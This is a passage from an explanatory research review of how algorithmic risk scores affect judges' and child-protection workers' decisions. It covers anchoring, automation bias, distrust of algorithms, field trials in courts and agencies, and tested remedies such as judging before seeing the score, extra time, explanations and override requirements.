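The score's influence, measured as the weight on advice and calculated between groups, averaged 0.61. When the score was lower than people's unaided estimate, its influence was nearly the same for Black and white defendants (0.61 and 0.60). When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants (p = 0.02). A score ten points above the unaided estimate would therefore raise the estimate by 6.8 points for a Black defendant and 5.4 for a white one.

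This is more direct evidence of selective adherence than the Dutch experiment provides, because the unaided group shows what people thought without the score. But the effect on the final estimates is small. Higher scores raised estimates by an average of 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, and this difference was not significant (p = 0.076). It became significant only when Green and Chen counted every prediction separately instead of averaging by defendant.

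Participants who saw the score were less accurate than the score alone, and the few who said they had followed it completely did best. Participants may therefore have been closer to the right weight for Black defendants, and may have erred by giving too little weight to high scores for white defendants. Whichever weight was right, the same high score counted more against Black defendants than against white defendants.

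Participants also gave a higher estimate than the score for 30.0 percent of Black defendants and 22.0 percent of white defendants, but race had no significant effect once Green and Chen took other characteristics into account. Participants went above the score for people with more prior arrests and convictions, a previous missed court date or a violent charge, and the Black defendants had longer records on average. The model had already used the record and the type of offence, so participants were probably counting them twice. This double counting can produce a racial gap even if participants don't respond to race itself.

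The scores reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants. Green and Chen counted a false positive whenever a participant estimated a defendant's risk at 50 percent or more and the predicted outcome did not occur. Adding the score closed about 39 percent of the gap between the unaided participants' false positive rate and the model's for both groups. With the score, the rate was still 18.3 percent for Black defendants and 9.0 percent for white defendants.

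### Judges and poor defendants

Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan found a much larger difference among real judges, this time by social class. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), 340 judges with sentencing experience read about a man convicted of a drug offence and chose probation, jail or prison. He was either a casual construction worker who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree. Some judges also saw risk information, which put him at moderate to high risk, and others did not. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* quotes the probability of jail or prison in each version:

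| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 |

The same information made judges harsher with the poor man and more lenient with the affluent one. If the four groups were about equal in size, the average incarceration rate stayed at 53 percent, so a court that monitored only its overall rate would conclude that the tool had no effect. With about 85 judges in each group, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, so the size of either change is uncertain. However, the 30-point difference between the two changes is unlikely to be due to chance.

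Skeem, Scurich and Monahan think poverty can make a crime seem more excusable but also make another crime seem more likely, and sentencing judges consider both. Without risk information, judges may have thought mainly about blame and treated the poor man more leniently. The risk information drew their attention to the risk of another crime, where poverty counted against him. Judges may also have found the same risk information more alarming for the poor man because it fitted a stereotype, which would be selective adherence.

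These explanations call for different responses. If judges read the same score differently, a clearer statement of what it means might help. If the score changed judges' goals, they could understand it perfectly and still sentence the poor defendant more harshly. Such a change in goals would resemble the change in decision rule that Green and Chen found in their bail and loan experiments.

Some judges may have reasoned that unemployment and little schooling predict reoffending. That would justify a different estimate only if the tool had left these facts out, and many tools, such as COMPAS, already include them. The researchers also warn that their experiment may overstate the effect. They chose a case in which either probation or prison was reasonable, and a written summary makes a defendant's job stand out more than a real hearing would.

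### Is distrust the larger problem?

Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. People who show it reject algorithmic advice even when they have good evidence that it is more accurate than human judgement, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake they would forgive in a person. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, looked for both errors in interviews with 13 practitioners in children's services in Britain and the United States. Nine combined the tool's output with their own judgement, five ignored it and only one deferred to it. (Some fell into more than one category.)

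The one interviewee who deferred to the tool said that even five warning flags would not decide a case. But when asked later about a child with five flags whom she knew and had no worries about, she said she would investigate at once. Snow suspects that this reflected caution about a possible danger more than faith in the tool. None of the 13 interviewees described closing a case against their own judgement because the tool rated it low risk.

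Interviews are a weak test for automation bias, though, because people don't know about the mistakes they overlook. The practitioner with the five flags didn't recognise her own deference. Five of the 13 interviewees had not yet used their tool in daily work and could only say what they expected to do. The interviews are better evidence of why people distrust tools. Some who ignored the tool didn't know what data it used, or wrongly believed that it left out case notes. One objected that it might not be "100% accurate every time", although no social worker is either.

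Other reasons for distrust were sound. One practitioner went to a school to discuss a child the tool had flagged as high risk, and learned that the child had died. The tool's data were often out of date, and her complaints about this had changed nothing. A colleague who had joined a project to improve the data kept using the tool and worked around the delays.

Seven of the nine practitioners who combined the tool with their own judgement still showed signs of bias. Several said they would be more cautious with a low-risk child because the tool had been wrong about a similar child the week before, much as judges became stricter after a shocking case. Some were comfortable with the tool largely because it agreed with them, which is a mild form of selective adherence.

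Experiments that measure accuracy find too little reliance on algorithms more often than too much. Participants in *Disparate Interactions* would have done better by copying the algorithm's score. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, although the two overlapped.

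People who rely too little on an algorithm do not always distrust algorithms. The Dutch citizens rejected the consultants' score as often as the algorithm's, so they seem to have preferred the written evaluation to any number. The civil servants did show distrust of algorithms, but only after a national scandal about one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc add that pilots, among whom automation bias is well documented, work every day with systems that rarely fail. Officials might also defer more to a tool after years of good experience with it.

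Whether automation bias or distrust of the tool causes more mistakes depends on how often the tool is right when the reviewer disagrees with it. Suppose they disagree about 100 yes-or-no predictions, and the tool is right about 60 of them. In 15 of the other 40, the file clearly shows that the tool is wrong. A careful reviewer who overrides only those 15 gets 75 right. One who always follows the tool gets 60 right, and one who always overrides it gets 40, so distrust causes many more mistakes than automation bias. If the tool is right about only 45 and the file again clearly shows 15 of its mistakes, the careful reviewer gets 60 right, the one who always follows gets 45, and the one who always overrides gets 55, so automation bias causes more mistakes.

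A reviewer would need to know how accurate a tool is, but the participants in *Disparate Interactions* could not tell. Their ratings of the model's accuracy had no significant relation to its actual accuracy on the 25 defendants they saw, and participants who were more confident in their own predictions tended to predict worse.

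## What happened when courts and child protection agencies introduced scores

Laboratory experiments can isolate one influence on a decision, but judges and caseworkers who receive scores at work face all of the influences at once, along with any useful information the scores contain. Researchers can measure the combined effect by showing officials a score in some cases and withholding it in others. If anchoring and automation bias are strong in these workplaces, decisions should move noticeably towards the scores, whether or not the decisions improve.

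### The first trial in a criminal court

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues describe what they believe is the first randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in real criminal cases. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a court employee numbered new cases in sequence. The judge at the first hearing received a printout only in even-numbered cases. The printout showed the PSA scores, the defendant's age and criminal history, and a recommendation from the county's release matrix.

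The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases defendants on a signed promise to return to court. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The lawyers sometimes added details about the arrest or the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases, about 40 percent of the full trial. When the judge had the printout, the decision matched the recommendation 75.5 percent of the time. That may look like heavy reliance on the tool, but the decision also matched 69.9 percent of the time when the judge had no printout and couldn't have been following it. The printout therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the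 recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, but in the trial's own table that is the figure for cases without the printout.)

The judge's decisions often matched the PSA's recommendations even when the judge didn't see the printout, partly because both are based in part on the criminal record, and partly because both were for release in most cases. Among defendants whose printout the judge didn't see, the tool recommended a signature bond for 64 percent, and the judge gave one to 75 percent. If the judge had picked that 75 percent at random, the decisions would still have matched the recommendations 57 percent of the time.

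The table shows how often the judge set cash bail:

| PSA recommendation | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| All cases | 25.2% (238 of 943) | 25.6% (243 of 948) |

The judge became stricter when the tool recommended cash bail and slightly more lenient when it recommended a signature bond. These shifts cancelled out, so the overall rate hardly changed. The difference between the first two rows grew from 28 to 40 percentage points, so the recommendation's effect was about 12 points, with a margin of error of about 8.

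*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports on the full trial, which enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. It also found modest shifts towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, 45 percent received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58 percent when it was not. Most of the others received cash bail of $500 or less. The prosecution and defence saw the printout too, so some of its influence may have come through their arguments.

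### Did the judge make fewer mistakes?

A judge can make the mistake of giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again, or of setting cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again without it. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake, because of the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore estimate only the difference in mistakes between the two groups of cases.

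Suppose that N out of every 100 defendants would be arrested again if they all received signature bonds. The judge sets cash bail for b of the 100, and m of those with signature bonds are arrested again. Then N − m of the people with cash bail would also have been arrested again, and the other b − (N − m) received cash bail unnecessarily. The total number of mistakes is

m + b − (N − m) = b + 2m − N

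Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out of the comparison. In Imai and colleagues' slightly earlier version of the data, b was 25.2 and m was 22.4 without the printout, which gives 70.0 − N mistakes per 100 defendants. With the printout, b was 25.6 and m was 21.3, which gives 68.2 − N. There were therefore about 1.8 fewer mistakes per 100 defendants with the printout.

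This difference could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error on these raw counts is about seven. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the defendants' characteristics and found no significant change in mistakes about missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. A modest improvement or modest harm is still possible.

They also estimated that following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions. Angelova and colleagues found that about 90 percent of bail judges in another city did worse than a tool, but they compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases and the judge set it in about 25 percent. A stricter rule will usually impose more unnecessary bail even if it ranks defendants just as well. The county's matrix determined which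 scores led to a cash bail recommendation, so the problem may be the matrix and not the scores.

Whether the judge or the tool did better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the judge's unaided decisions were clearly better only if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed court date after a signature bond. Below that ratio, the data don't show which did better.

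### Why defendants' behaviour hardly changed

In the full trial, 28 percent of defendants were arrested again when the printout was available and 27 percent when it was not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant effect on missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail or racial fairness.

They offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high and low failure-to-appear scores missed court at fairly similar rates. Bail may also have had little effect on defendants' behavior. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave after a signature bond but not after a small cash bail.

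If that estimate is right, the trial could hardly have detected better judgement from defendants' behaviour. If the printout changed six of every 100 decisions, and 5 percent of the affected defendants behaved differently as a result, it would change the behaviour of only about three defendants in 1,000, even if every changed decision was an improvement. The bail decisions are therefore much better evidence of how the printout influenced the judge.

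### Virginia, and studies without random assignment

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003. It recommended alternatives to prison for some low-risk offenders, and judges could depart from the recommendation. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that an offender's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while being Black was associated with longer ones.

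Some of these departures may reflect aims other than preventing crime. For example, courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, although young people reoffend more often than older ones. A judge who is lenient with a young offender may fully understand the risk. The racial difference is harder to defend this way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest it may come from bias against an out-group, though facts missing from the data could also contribute.

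The tool's influence on Virginia's judges weakened over time, so familiarity did not make them more deferential. When Stevenson and Doleac simulated judges always following the recommendations, sentences were shorter and fewer people went to prison, but reoffending was slightly higher. The reoffending estimate is uncertain because it assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score.

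Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies of risk tools in a 2019 meta-analysis, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize. The odds of incarceration were lower where officials used a tool (an odds ratio of 0.63), and so were the odds of reoffending (0.85). The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40 percent of offenders were locked up and 30 percent reoffended without a tool, these ratios would mean that about 30 percent were locked up and 27 percent reoffended with one.

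These benefits are substantial, but the tools may not have caused them. Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias (here meaning flaws in the research design) and rated the overall evidence as low in strength. Many such studies compare decisions before and after an agency adopts a tool, and agencies often make other reforms at the same time.

MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* shows how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be. MDRC, a research organization, found that most of the changes in release conditions happened at a step before staff had completed the PSA report. The score could have had at most a small effect on judges, but in a before-and-after comparison all the changes would have appeared to come from the score.

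### A trial with child protection teams in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals. About 170 workers took part, meeting each weekday morning in teams of about six to decide which families to investigate. The members of each team changed from meeting to meeting. Someone read the hotline report aloud, one team member looked up each child's score, and the team talked until everyone agreed.

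Like Allegheny County's, the score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted the child's removal from home within two years. It was based mainly on the family's history with child protection and didn't include the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly all the information it used. A computer randomly assigned each family to have its scores shown to the teams or hidden, and the assignment stayed the same if someone reported the family again. Workers didn't have to consult the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

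Access to the scores didn't change the investigation rate, which stayed at about 30 percent of referrals. But the children whose scores the teams could see had 29 percent fewer later hospital visits for injuries, a drop of 0.06 visits per child from an average of 0.21. Grimon and Mills limited this analysis to 3,431 children from the trial's first year, so that injuries had time to appear. They hadn't planned this restriction in advance, but their main hospital results also held in the full sample.

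The size of the effect is uncertain, with a margin of error from about 6 to 51 percent. Much of the harm was concentrated in a few children. Grimon and Mills combined several kinds of hospital visit into an index of harm, and only about 34 children were in its top 1 percent. Without the score, 1.6 percent of children were in that group, and access to the score reduced the share by 1.1 percentage points. A few unusual families could therefore affect the results considerably.

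Fewer injuries do not necessarily mean less abuse. Visits that doctors explicitly recorded as maltreatment were rare and showed no detectable change. A real fall in injuries is a more convincing explanation than families avoiding hospitals for fear of another report, because Grimon and Mills found no significant drop in total hospital visits and no effect on visits for cancer or COVID, which should be unrelated to maltreatment.

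### What the teams did with the score

The number of investigations didn't rise, so Grimon and Mills attribute the benefit to better choices about which families to investigate. When teams could see scores, the children they investigated had suffered more harm before the referral, and those they didn't investigate suffered less harm afterwards.

The teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores, although both simple deference to the tool and the selective accessibility theory of anchoring predict that they would. Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring an investigation above some score would probably not have helped, because workers identified high-scoring children who later came to little harm.

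The teams' notes suggest that, with access to the score, they paid more attention to every child in the referral, to which adult had custody, and to what was new in the hotline report. The gains came mostly from complicated referrals. Grimon and Mills think the score summarized the family's history, which let the team think about the current allegation.

This explanation is plausible but not proven. The notes contain only what a team member chose to write down, so they can't show what anyone thought. The tool's screen listed each child separately, which may have reminded teams to discuss every child. The length of discussions did not change significantly, so if the score saved effort, the teams spent that effort on other parts of the same case.

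The score may also have corrected a bias that workers already had. Without it, they investigated Black children much more often than other children with similar risk factors. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, and Grimon and Mills found no measurable increase in harm. This result is the opposite of selective adherence, but it needs a larger test because only 3.6 percent of the children, about 170, were recorded as Black.

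### Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) examines a later stage, when supervisors decide which investigations need closer scrutiny. The randomized evaluation covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who could see the score also had the standard case records.

Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that access to the score widened racial disparities.

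Unlike the Colorado teams, these supervisors intervened more when a score was high. They may have been deferring to the score, responding sensibly to new information, or both. The fall in later reports suggests that the additional interventions helped, but it isn't conclusive. A child in foster care spends less time with the family that prompted the first report, so another report is less likely whether or not the placement was necessary. Reports are also only a rough indication of harm. The hospital records in Colorado are better evidence because they don't depend on someone deciding to call a hotline.

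### Recordings of caseworkers in Douglas County

Neither of these trials shows what workers said when they disagreed with a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, from soon after the county introduced a similar tool. The teams discussed 207 referrals, spending about 12 minutes on each. For a random subset of referrals, the team could see a score from 1 to 20. Workers were told to look at it only after discussing the case and reaching an initial assessment.

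Workers welcomed scores that agreed with the team's view and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in the middle unhelpful. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another considered middle scores useless.

Ignoring a middling score is sometimes reasonable, because the team has to decide whether to investigate and an average score may not favour either choice. But the scale can mislead people about what counts as average. A 12 out of 20 looks like a slightly more than even chance of removal, when the chance was below 5 percent for children with scores under 9 and only 35 percent for those with a 20. The screen also showed the percentage for each score, but workers discussed only the score. Showing the percentage more prominently might have framed cases with middling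 scores as fairly low risk.

When a score surprised them, workers usually explained why the tool was wrong instead of reconsidering their decision. They said it relied too much on old events, gave too much weight to facts such as a parent's drinking, or lacked information about the family's situation. In one referral with a score of 19, the team decided not to investigate because the concerns were in the past and the agency had already looked into them.

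Some of these objections were sound. The tool didn't use the new allegation, so a child with a fresh injury and no family history could get a low score. Others were mistaken. Workers sometimes assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, but the tool didn't use criminal records. Workers also applied the objections unevenly. A low score that is unreliable because a family has no recorded history is just as unreliable when it supports the team's decision to close the case.

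Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had planned to close a case of possible physical abuse, but took some unexplained cuts more seriously after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 led workers to contact colleagues who were handling another report about the same child. In both cases the score led workers to look again at the evidence, much as Grimon and Mills describe.

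Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant relationship between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), which they take as further evidence that workers didn't adjust to the scores. This evidence is weak because the estimate is so imprecise that a score ten points higher could have cut the odds of an investigation by more than half or raised them by about 80 percent. The test also measures agreement, which can be low even if the score influences people and high in a court where the judge never sees the score.

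The recordings come from a larger randomized trial by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman. According to Eiermann and colleagues, access to the tool made workers slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals and no less likely to close low-risk ones. They suggest that workers worried more about missing a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation.

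### Scores in the morning but not in the afternoon

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States where screening teams could see scores in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones because of a technical limitation. Vaithianathan also led the development of the similar tool in Grimon and Mills's trial, so this evaluation is not fully independent.

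If morning and afternoon teams had received similar cases, the restriction would have worked much like random assignment. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a difference-in-differences design in their abstract, which would measure how the gap between morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool arrived. But they explain in their limitations section that they couldn't use this design because the timestamps were too unreliable to show which earlier cases belonged to which session.

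The remaining comparisons are much weaker. After the tool arrived, morning teams sent 48 percent of referrals for further assessment and afternoon teams sent 37 percent, but the sessions also differed in who had made the reports and what the reports alleged. Without earlier data, nobody can tell how much of the gap existed before the tool. Morning facilitators could also choose whether to look at the score, and may have done so more often in certain kinds of case.

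Subject to those limits, the study suggests that teams using the score sent fewer low-risk families for assessment and about as many high-risk ones. The estimated reduction for low-risk families was about 14 percentage points in a simple comparison and 9 points after Haim and Vaithianathan adjusted for the supervisor, the date and the details of the referral. Use of the tool grew over time, but its effects faded. Workers may have started to disregard it, or they may have learned to predict its scores and no longer needed it.

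The county's screen also coloured each score from green to red. Referrals just over the line from orange ("high") to red ("very high") were more likely to get a formal investigation than almost identical ones just below it. At the line between "very low" and "low", crossing into the riskier category reduced the chance of assessment, the opposite of what the labels would suggest. The other two lines had no clear effect. The result at the red line could be a framing effect like the one Albright found with Kentucky's labels, but the contradictory result at the lowest line means it could well be due to chance.

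### Is the gap between laboratory and field real?

Scores appear to have smaller effects in courts and agencies than in many laboratory studies, partly because their influence is less visible in yes-or-no decisions than in ratings. The Dane County judge made yes-or-no decisions, and agreement with the tool rose by 5.6 percentage points. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, which also used yes-or-no answers, people changed about 7 percent of their predictions. These figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think the judge was much less open to influence than people in an experiment.

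The field results also vary. Kentucky's recommendation changed bail decisions by about 15 percentage points, a much larger effect than the printout had on how often Dane County judges agreed with the recommendation. But Kentucky's recommendation carried the legislature's authority, and judges had to give a reason for overriding it.

Reviewers at work usually know more about a case than participants in an experiment, which probably explains part of the remaining gap. The Dane County judge had the police officer's account, and the Colorado teams could look up nearly everything behind the score, so a small response to the score can be sensible. Better information also helps reviewers notice errors, as it seems to have done in Allegheny County.

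The evidence that expertise helps people resist wrong recommendations is weaker. Maryland's judges followed wrong recommendations least in the kinds of case they saw most often, but experienced German judges were as susceptible to anchors as junior lawyers. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that less experienced screeners may rely more on the score, but they couldn't test this. None of the trials compared experts with novices who had the same files and scores.

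Accountability could weaken or strengthen a score's influence. A worker who has to justify a decision to colleagues may check the evidence more carefully. But in one Douglas County meeting, workers worried that a supervisor might reverse their decision to close a case because of its score. Fear of blame gives workers a reason to act on a high score even when they think it is wrong, but much less reason to act on a low one.

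Infrequent use also reduces the average effect, because a score can't influence a team that never looks at it. Grimon and Mills's main estimates cover every family whose score was available, even if nobody checked it. Their index of harm fell by an average of 0.061 standard deviations. If the score helped only in the 73 percent of cases where the team recorded it, the reduction in those cases was about 0.083.

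Opposite effects can also cancel out, as they did in the Dane County judge's overall rate of cash bail. Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the printout also made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom the tool rated as risky. In Skeem, Scurich and Monahan's experiment, opposite effects on poor and affluent defendants left the average almost unchanged.

If a score's useful information prevents as many mistakes as the bias it introduces causes, a trial that compares decisions with and without the score will also find no change in accuracy, even if the bias is large. A trial could help isolate anchoring by varying whether officials see the score before or after the file, but the trials in Dane County, Northampton County and Colorado varied only whether officials had access to the score.

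## Tested remedies and the human-review rules that depend on them

An agency can try to reduce anchoring or automation bias without changing the tool. It can ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the score, give them more time, explain the score, or change what an override requires. Many laws on government algorithms assume that reviewers can notice a bad score and will act on it, so tests of these remedies also provide some evidence on whether that assumption is correct.

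### Judging before seeing the score

A reviewer who forms a view of a case before seeing the score can compare the two, and may read the file without looking for facts that fit the score. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that makes people think before they accept an answer.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested such a step with 150 people in Spain. Participants read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement as high, medium or low. The other group gave their own judgement first. Both groups read the statements before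 seeing the rating, so the experiment tested the effect of recording a judgement before seeing the score, not the effect of reading the file before seeing it.

| Third case, with a wrong AI rating | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement correct | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The large gap in the first row is expected, because the people who judged first hadn't yet seen the wrong rating. The second row is the real test of the remedy, and its difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.256). Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the AI's rating and only 32 afterwards, a net loss of 17 correct answers.

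Only 25 of the 150 participants ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong rating, while 67 chose "medium", apparently as a compromise between the witnesses and the AI. Nobody had told them how accurate the AI was, so some movement towards its rating was reasonable, and a three-point scale doesn't allow small adjustments.

The second experiment used 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who hadn't yet seen the AI's wrong rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for people who had seen it. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. Judging first again didn't protect people from the AI's errors when they decided with its rating on the screen. About 31 percent of those who judged first were right on all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 30 percent of the others.

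Judging first may also lower accuracy in some cases. In the first experiment, 63 percent of the people who saw the AI's rating first judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35 percent of those who judged without it. The second experiment showed no significant difference of this kind.

Other experiments are more encouraging. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Agudo and colleagues report that when the AI's advice was wrong, participants who answered before seeing it were more accurate and followed it less than those who saw it first, although some still followed it. In Green and Chen's experiment on pretrial risk, participants who made a prediction both before and after seeing the risk score were the most accurate. Making their own prediction first may have helped them average it with the score.

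A written judgement made before seeing the score is useful even if it doesn't improve the decision, because it shows how far the score moved the reviewer. Without one, it is hard to tell whether reviewers deferred to the tool or would have agreed with it anyway. Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a tool that rates the risk of reoffending for prisoners in Catalonia. Officials there depart from its rating only 3.2 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of the people it rates as high risk reoffend. These figures suggest deference, but nobody knows how often the officials would have agreed with RisCanvi on their own. The Dane County judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 70 percent of cases without seeing it.

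Agudo and colleagues suggest reversing the roles, so that the official decides, the AI points out possible mistakes, and a third person settles any disagreement. They didn't test this arrangement, which would also require more staff.

### More time

If people anchor because they stop adjusting too soon, more time should reduce anchoring. Rastogi and colleagues tested this in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, whose use of the term "anchoring bias" Collins criticizes. In their first experiment, online workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to predict whether a student would pass a class. The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions. Workers with 25 seconds disagreed with those eight more often than workers with less time. The researchers took this as evidence that more time reduces anchoring.

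Collins finds the analysis weak. The paper gives only one statistical test of this pattern, and judging by the confidence interval, the result was barely significant. Rastogi and colleagues didn't register a plan in advance, explain their choice of method or publish their data, so other researchers can't check whether a different analysis would give the same answer. Collins also suspects an error in the chart, because workers appear to have disagreed with the AI's other predictions implausibly rarely.

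The second experiment tested a less time-consuming version of the remedy, in which workers got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. This did no more for overall accuracy than the other arrangements in that experiment, although it would suit a busy court because it reserves time for the cases where the tool's confidence is lowest. A tool's confidence can't reflect facts missing from its input, so a reviewer might get the least time for a case in which the file contradicts the score.

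Röseler and colleagues found no effect of time limits on anchoring by arbitrary numbers. A medical study provides better evidence that time matters for expert users of an algorithm. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's predictions. They judged half of the images in each round under a ten-second countdown.

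| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error, with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = none, 1 = complete) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct answers replaced by the AI's wrong one | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |

The AI made the experts more accurate on average, and they relied on it more when a countdown made them hurry (p = 0.017). Some of that increase was sensible, because the countdown made the experts' own estimates worse but left the AI's predictions unchanged. It is unknown whether 0.48 was the best weight to give the AI without a countdown. If it was, the formula for combining two independent estimates gives about 0.54 with a countdown, which matches what the experts did.

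The last row of the table shows how often an expert correctly judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25 percent, the threshold for a common genetic test, and then followed the AI to the wrong side. Rosbach and colleagues call this 7 percent rate automation bias. It may be too high, because people who repeat an estimate after two weeks will sometimes cross the threshold anyway, and no group repeated the task without the AI. The denominator also includes images on which the AI was right, so the rate doesn't show how often the experts accepted a wrong prediction when they saw one.

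The experts changed 38 correct answers to wrong ones in line with the AI, and 29 wrong answers to correct ones. A tool can therefore reduce average error while causing slightly more mistakes than it corrects at the threshold that determines what happens next, and courts and agencies also decide by thresholds.

When the experts wrongly followed the AI, their average error was 19 points without the countdown and 28 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with only 19 cases in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance. Experts with more years in the field relied on the AI less, which fits the theory that knowledge protects people from anchoring.

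### Explanations

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites several experiments in which explanations didn't improve people's use of algorithmic predictions. Some explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. An explanation should still help a reviewer if it reveals a mistake that the score alone would hide. In Allegheny County, for example, a screen that showed the tool's inputs might have exposed the false zeros.

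*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when using them is easier than doing the task unaided and when people have a reason to look closely. The PSA report comes close to meeting the first condition because a judge can compare its nine factors with the criminal record. A chart showing how much each of several hundred inputs contributed to a score would be much harder to check.

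The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment saw explanations as well. The screen marked the cells the AI had detected and showed typical examples, but the pathologists followed some of the AI's mistakes anyway. Every pathologist who saw the AI's prediction also saw the explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation helped.

Explanations can also persuade, as Claude Code's arguments seem to have persuaded many of the data analysts. A reviewer needs an explanation that makes the score easier to test, which may differ from one that makes it more convincing.

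Spatola also reports that systems that gave people direct answers made them more reliant over time, and that this reliance later made them worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article gives no figures for either effect. If the finding holds for officials, a short experiment would understate the problem.

### The price of an override

Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for an override, and Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval for one. Such requirements are meant to prevent careless overrides, but they also make it easier to leave a wrong recommendation in place.

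In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a small requirement of this kind with 2,784 online participants. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was right. Half had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's.

Participants who had to supply a figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures, both incorrect and correct. Their overall accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others, but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for personal characteristics. The abstract mentions only that people accepted more incorrect suggestions. The results fit a simpler description, that the extra work made people less willing to override the AI at all. Whether that helps depends on how many of the overrides they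 avoided would have been mistakes.

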